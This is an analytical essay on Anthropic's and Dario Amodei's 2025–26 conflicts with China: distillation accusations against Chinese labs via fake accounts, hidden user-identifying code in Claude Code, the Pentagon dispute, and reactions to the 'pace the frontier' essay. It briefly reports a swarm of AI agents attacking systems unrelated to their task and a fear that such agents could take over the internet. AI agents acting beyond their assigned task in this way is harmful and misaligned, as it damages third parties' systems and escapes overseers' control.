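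On at least one issue, OpenAI took a harder line than Amodei. Its March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and proposed that allied countries ban Chinese-made models that threaten privacy or security. Amodei denies ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models, and Chhabra asked only for voluntary standards that would encourage allies to prefer American ones. OpenAI has also publicly accused Chinese law enforcement of running a large campaign to suppress dissent, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes the company's evidence. In June 2026 OpenAI accused China-linked accounts of stirring up opposition to American data centers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026).

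Amodei stands out more clearly on chips. Weeks before Anthropic announced the ownership rule, Altman told CNBC that he doubted export controls would work. Mark Zuckerberg wanted the world's standard open model to be American, but he pursued that by giving Meta's models away.

Judged by language alone, Alexandr Wang is Amodei's strongest rival for the title of "most anti-China" AI chief executive. In January 2025, when he ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told President Trump that America must win "the AI war". Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, published the following week, was mild by comparison. But Wang left to join Meta that June, so he was no longer the chief executive of an AI company when Anthropic announced its ban in September.

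## The 2026 disputes over copied models and slowing AI

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei likened chip sales to arming North Korea. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), he also claimed that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. At the time, Chinese complaints about him came mainly from programmers and technology writers. By mid-September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman had answered a question about one of his essays, and state media were using arguments that had appeared in the technology press months earlier.

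### The February accusation

On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or 1%.

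The labs reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses and the data attached to requests. Some of the behaviour it described is hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces good training data for a reasoning model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

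Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for export controls. Many people had taken the Chinese labs' rapid progress as proof that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied that this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that copying on such a scale requires advanced chips. A year earlier, Amodei had attributed DeepSeek's V3 to good engineering on a normal curve of falling costs, and had also argued for chip export controls. Both explanations could be true, since they concern different models. But if ingenuity and copying are both reasons for export controls, it is hard to see what kind of Chinese progress would count against them.

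### Chinese readings of the Pentagon dispute

On the day Anthropic made the accusation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned the company to the Pentagon and demanded that it remove Claude's safeguards for military use. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Chinese social media users enjoyed the irony when, within days, President Trump barred Anthropic from federal contracts and Hegseth said he would label it a supply chain risk, as the US had done with Huawei.

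According to ChinaTalk's summary, 36Kr argued that Anthropic's distillation post was a lobbying document, timed to use the China threat to win its contract dispute with the Pentagon. "Lobbying document" is fair, because Anthropic asked policymakers to act and argued for export controls. The only evidence for the claim about the Pentagon is the post's date. If Anthropic wanted to placate Hegseth, it could have dropped its two restrictions. It also kept making distillation accusations long after the negotiations had failed.

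Another recurring charge was 贼喊捉贼, "the thief crying thief". Guancha's Guanxin column based it on Anthropic's scraping of the internet for training data, but the company's record with books is worse. It downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, according to court documents, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit, without admitting liability. A judge had found the training to be fair use, but did not extend that finding to keeping a permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic is therefore badly placed to criticize others for copying, though its past conduct is not evidence of whether the three labs did what it described.

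Guanxin also thought that Anthropic had accidentally advertised open-source AI. The company had traced some requests to individual researchers, which showed every customer how closely it could watch them. ChinaTalk objected that companies offering open models as an online service can watch their customers too. That is true, but anyone who runs an open model on their own machines avoids this monitoring.

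Other Chinese writers focused more on what the dispute revealed about America. TMTPost predicted that idealists who tried to balance commerce and ethics would end up "under the wheels of power". Many observers thought China had settled the matter years earlier by never pretending that AI companies could set limits on military use. Weijin Research, an independent analysis firm, had argued before the dispute that Anthropic's safety principles were also a "powerful commercial moat", especially with large companies and governments. Anthropic's loss of every federal contract made the claim about governments harder to believe.

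Xinzhi Observatory, the other Guancha column, gave the most sympathetic explanation. It traced Amodei's fear of powerful AI in anybody's hands to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. On this view, Anthropic refused the Pentagon and accused the Chinese labs for the same reason, and it "draws red lines in both directions". But the column accepted that Anthropic had joined America's technology contest with China by using the language of national security.

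This fits the Pentagon dispute better than 36Kr's reading does, since a company trying to please a military customer would hardly have picked a fight with it. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon only two uses of Claude, whereas it refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies at all and wants to keep advanced chips from them. Amodei also said in 2025 that his view would be different if China had become more liberal, so it clearly matters to him who controls the technology.

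### Alibaba and Claude Code

Anthropic made its next accusation in a June 10 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the US Senate banking committee. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had held about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through some 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic called this the largest distillation attack it knew of. When the letter became public two weeks later, Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) identified the accused lab as Qwen, which makes Alibaba's AI models.

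The totals are weaker evidence of distillation than they look, because they average about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days, and a programmer working with an AI agent could easily produce that many. The fake accounts show that somebody was evading Anthropic's restrictions, but every user of Claude in China has to do that. Anthropic says the main sign of distillation is many near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill. The evidence of such prompts comes from the company's own monitoring, and no independent party has checked it.

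Alibaba denied any misconduct. It also classified Claude Code as high-risk software and told all its staff to uninstall it, TMTPost reported. Anthropic's terms already barred Alibaba from using the tool, so the order suggests that some employees had it anyway. Using it would breach the terms, but would not by itself mean that they had distilled the model behind it.

Alibaba had good reason to be wary, because Anthropic had concealed the code that identified Chinese users. It did so with obfuscation, which makes code hard to read, and steganography, which hides information inside ordinary-looking data. By the end of July, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had issued a warning that named Claude Code. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the warning said the product had a serious "backdoor" risk because it could send a user's location and identity markers to remote servers without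 consent.

This was apparently the same warning that the National Vulnerability Database issued, which allowed people to upgrade to a clean version. Officials therefore seem to have objected more to the hidden code than to Claude itself. "Backdoor" is a strong word for code that sent information out, since the term usually means a way for outsiders to get into a system, but the complaint about consent is just as serious if the code is called something milder.

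Anthropic has publicly defended such monitoring as necessary to catch distillers. It announced in February that it was building "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to do this, and later said that automated classifiers did the monitoring and no staff read through conversations. There is some justification for secrecy, because a distiller who knows how a check works can evade it. But ordinary users had no way to know that their programming tool was also checking whether they were Chinese.

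The ministry's warning gave official weight to a grievance among programmers. In late August, Yuyuan Tantian used it to ask how a company convinced it was saving humanity had come to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

### The September essay

In late July Nvidia organised a letter defending open-weight models. Google signed it, and OpenAI eventually did too. Anthropic was the only leading US AI company that did not sign, according to *Anthropic之恶* ("The Evil of Anthropic"), an article on TMTPost. Amodei replied on July 28 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public.

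On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to continue training models but take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

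His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

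In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken.

The third step amounts to a proposal for talks with Beijing. Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but he also saw "grave danger" for America and other countries if China took the lead, because Chinese projects could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He asked the US to strengthen chip controls and crack down on distillation. Global Times quotes his hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

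Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Amodei's reasoning is more consistent than Xiang suggests. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If American companies lead by 12 months, they can spend up to 12 months on safety without falling behind. If export controls delay Chinese labs by another six months, the American companies can spend up to 18.

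The plan looks much less attractive to Beijing. Amodei wanted China to join a slowdown while the US tried to push it further behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what safety cooperation would even look like under those conditions. Bauschard also pointed out that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it had little time left to act. Its leaders might then move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI, before the advantage became permanent.

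Amodei also judged Chinese labs more harshly than American ones. He wrote that Chinese projects would run risks that US companies were "carefully preventing", although a dangerous failure at a US company had helped prompt the essay. He mentioned that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### The official replies

Global Times published an editorial the next day, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Asked about the essay on September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet ten days later, with AI governance among the expected topics.

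The US and Chinese governments were also in dispute over distillation. A few days before the essay, the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. China's Commerce Ministry called this groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the US of seeking a monopoly. In February, Anthropic had itself called distillation legitimate and widely used. Its complaint was about rivals who used fake accounts to copy Claude without permission, and the ministry's point about common practice doesn't address that.

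Global Times had good grounds for describing the essay as full of measures to contain China, since Amodei openly said he wanted to slow the country's progress. But the newspaper's editorial also accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). That accusation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan, whose last step is coordination with Beijing.

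In a separate news report, Global Times presented the argument that Amodei had commercial motives, which Chinese technology writers had been making since the DeepSeek essay. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that people who believe AI will decide the future of civilization start to see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. The newspaper also quoted Western sceptics, including the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya.

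Western critics disagreed about what was wrong with the essay. Shultz accused Amodei of agitating for an "AI Cold War", much as Global Times had. Leavy (2026) made the opposite complaint in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Some of the angriest language came from the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who published his blog post the day after the essay. Liu wrote, in Zhang's translation, that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang called the comparison abhorrent but thought Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against China.

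### "The Evil of Anthropic" and the commercial motive

*Anthropic之恶*, published on September 18 and written by Wang Hanxing of the outside account Dingjiao One (定焦One), sets Anthropic's actions against its preparations to go public. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1 and wrote to the senators about Alibaba nine days later. On September 10 it accused seven Chinese companies of distillation, with a new total of nearly 200 million exchanges, and the slowdown essay followed two days later. Wang argues that Anthropic can turn regulators against open models without calling for a ban, by continuing to associate them with theft and threats to national security. In his account, this would leave customers with fewer alternatives and give Anthropic a stronger pitch to investors.

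He compares Anthropic with AT&T, which once barred customers from connecting a device called the Carterfone to its telephone network. AT&T said it had to protect the network, but in 1968 US regulators found that the device did no harm and that the ban was unreasonable. The comparison works only if open models are also harmless, which is disputed.

Anthropic had money at stake. Wang cites estimates that its gross margin might exceed 80%, excluding training costs and the share it pays resellers. Competition from Chinese models had also grown more serious since Davos. Moonshot was reportedly negotiating to sell its open model Kimi K3 through Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a leader has less to lose from a slower race. The one step Anthropic took alone, admitting outside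 evaluators, did not oblige it to slow down.

Wang's argument from timing is weaker. Anthropic acted or commented on China so often in 2026 that some of it was bound to fall near an important date for investors. He also notes that the company's valuation passed $1 trillion on a private share market soon after the February accusation. But its annualized revenue was growing from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $60 billion, which seems a much better explanation.

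The commercial reading also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon what it wanted, a decision that cost it federal contracts. Amodei's support for export controls hardly changed between January 2025, when Anthropic had no reasoning model and DeepSeek was undercutting its prices, and September 2026, when Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. Someone who adopted whatever policy suited the business would probably have shifted more. Zhang thinks that political analysts in Beijing look at balance sheets and opinion polls but underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold these beliefs. Commercial interest may well explain when Anthropic speaks up and how loudly, but it is less useful for explaining Amodei's views on chips.

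### Jeffrey Ding's criticism

Amodei could be sincere and still be wrong about China. In May Anthropic published a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies gain a commanding lead through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI. In the other, they fail to act and China's Communist Party stays close behind. Jeffrey Ding compared the paper to religious dogma in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* and challenged seven of its assumptions.

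| Anthropic's assumption, according to Ding | His reply |
|---|---|
| The next two years will decide the contest | He has heard that such AI is "two years away" since 2017 |
| New AI capabilities spread almost at once | Electricity took decades to transform armies |
| If the models are equal, China will make better use of them | Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the US rate |
| Either democratic or authoritarian AI will prevail | Companies mix the two: the US startup Perplexity offers a Chinese model |
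| The Party would get first access to a Chinese model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos | Partly valid, but the relevant Chinese rules are unclear |
| Chinese labs depend on large-scale distillation | A company that settled a piracy case is the wrong one to complain |
| A close race makes developers less careful | A large US lead may be no safer, and chip controls undermine cooperation |

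His reply about distillation is the weakest, because the piracy case doesn't show how much Chinese labs depend on copying. The joke about "two years away" also looks worse now, because by September 2026, within the period Amodei had predicted, AI was already speeding up its own development. One reader complained under the article that Ding had barely considered this possibility.

Ding's argument about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army, is much stronger. Anthropic had written that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding had studied more than ten technologies used across the whole economy and found that they spread slowly, because organisations have to change before they can use them well. He gave an example from OpenAI, where three engineers built a product entirely from AI-written code. For a time the team had to spend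 every Friday cleaning up bad output. An army would have far more to reorganise, although AI might speed this up by doing some of the reorganising.

The speed of diffusion matters because export controls encourage China to build its own advanced chips, a drawback that takes years to appear. If Ding is right that AI will need a decade or more to change the balance of power, and Chinese chipmakers catch up in the 10 to 15 years that Amodei estimated, China could have its own advanced chips just as they begin to matter most.
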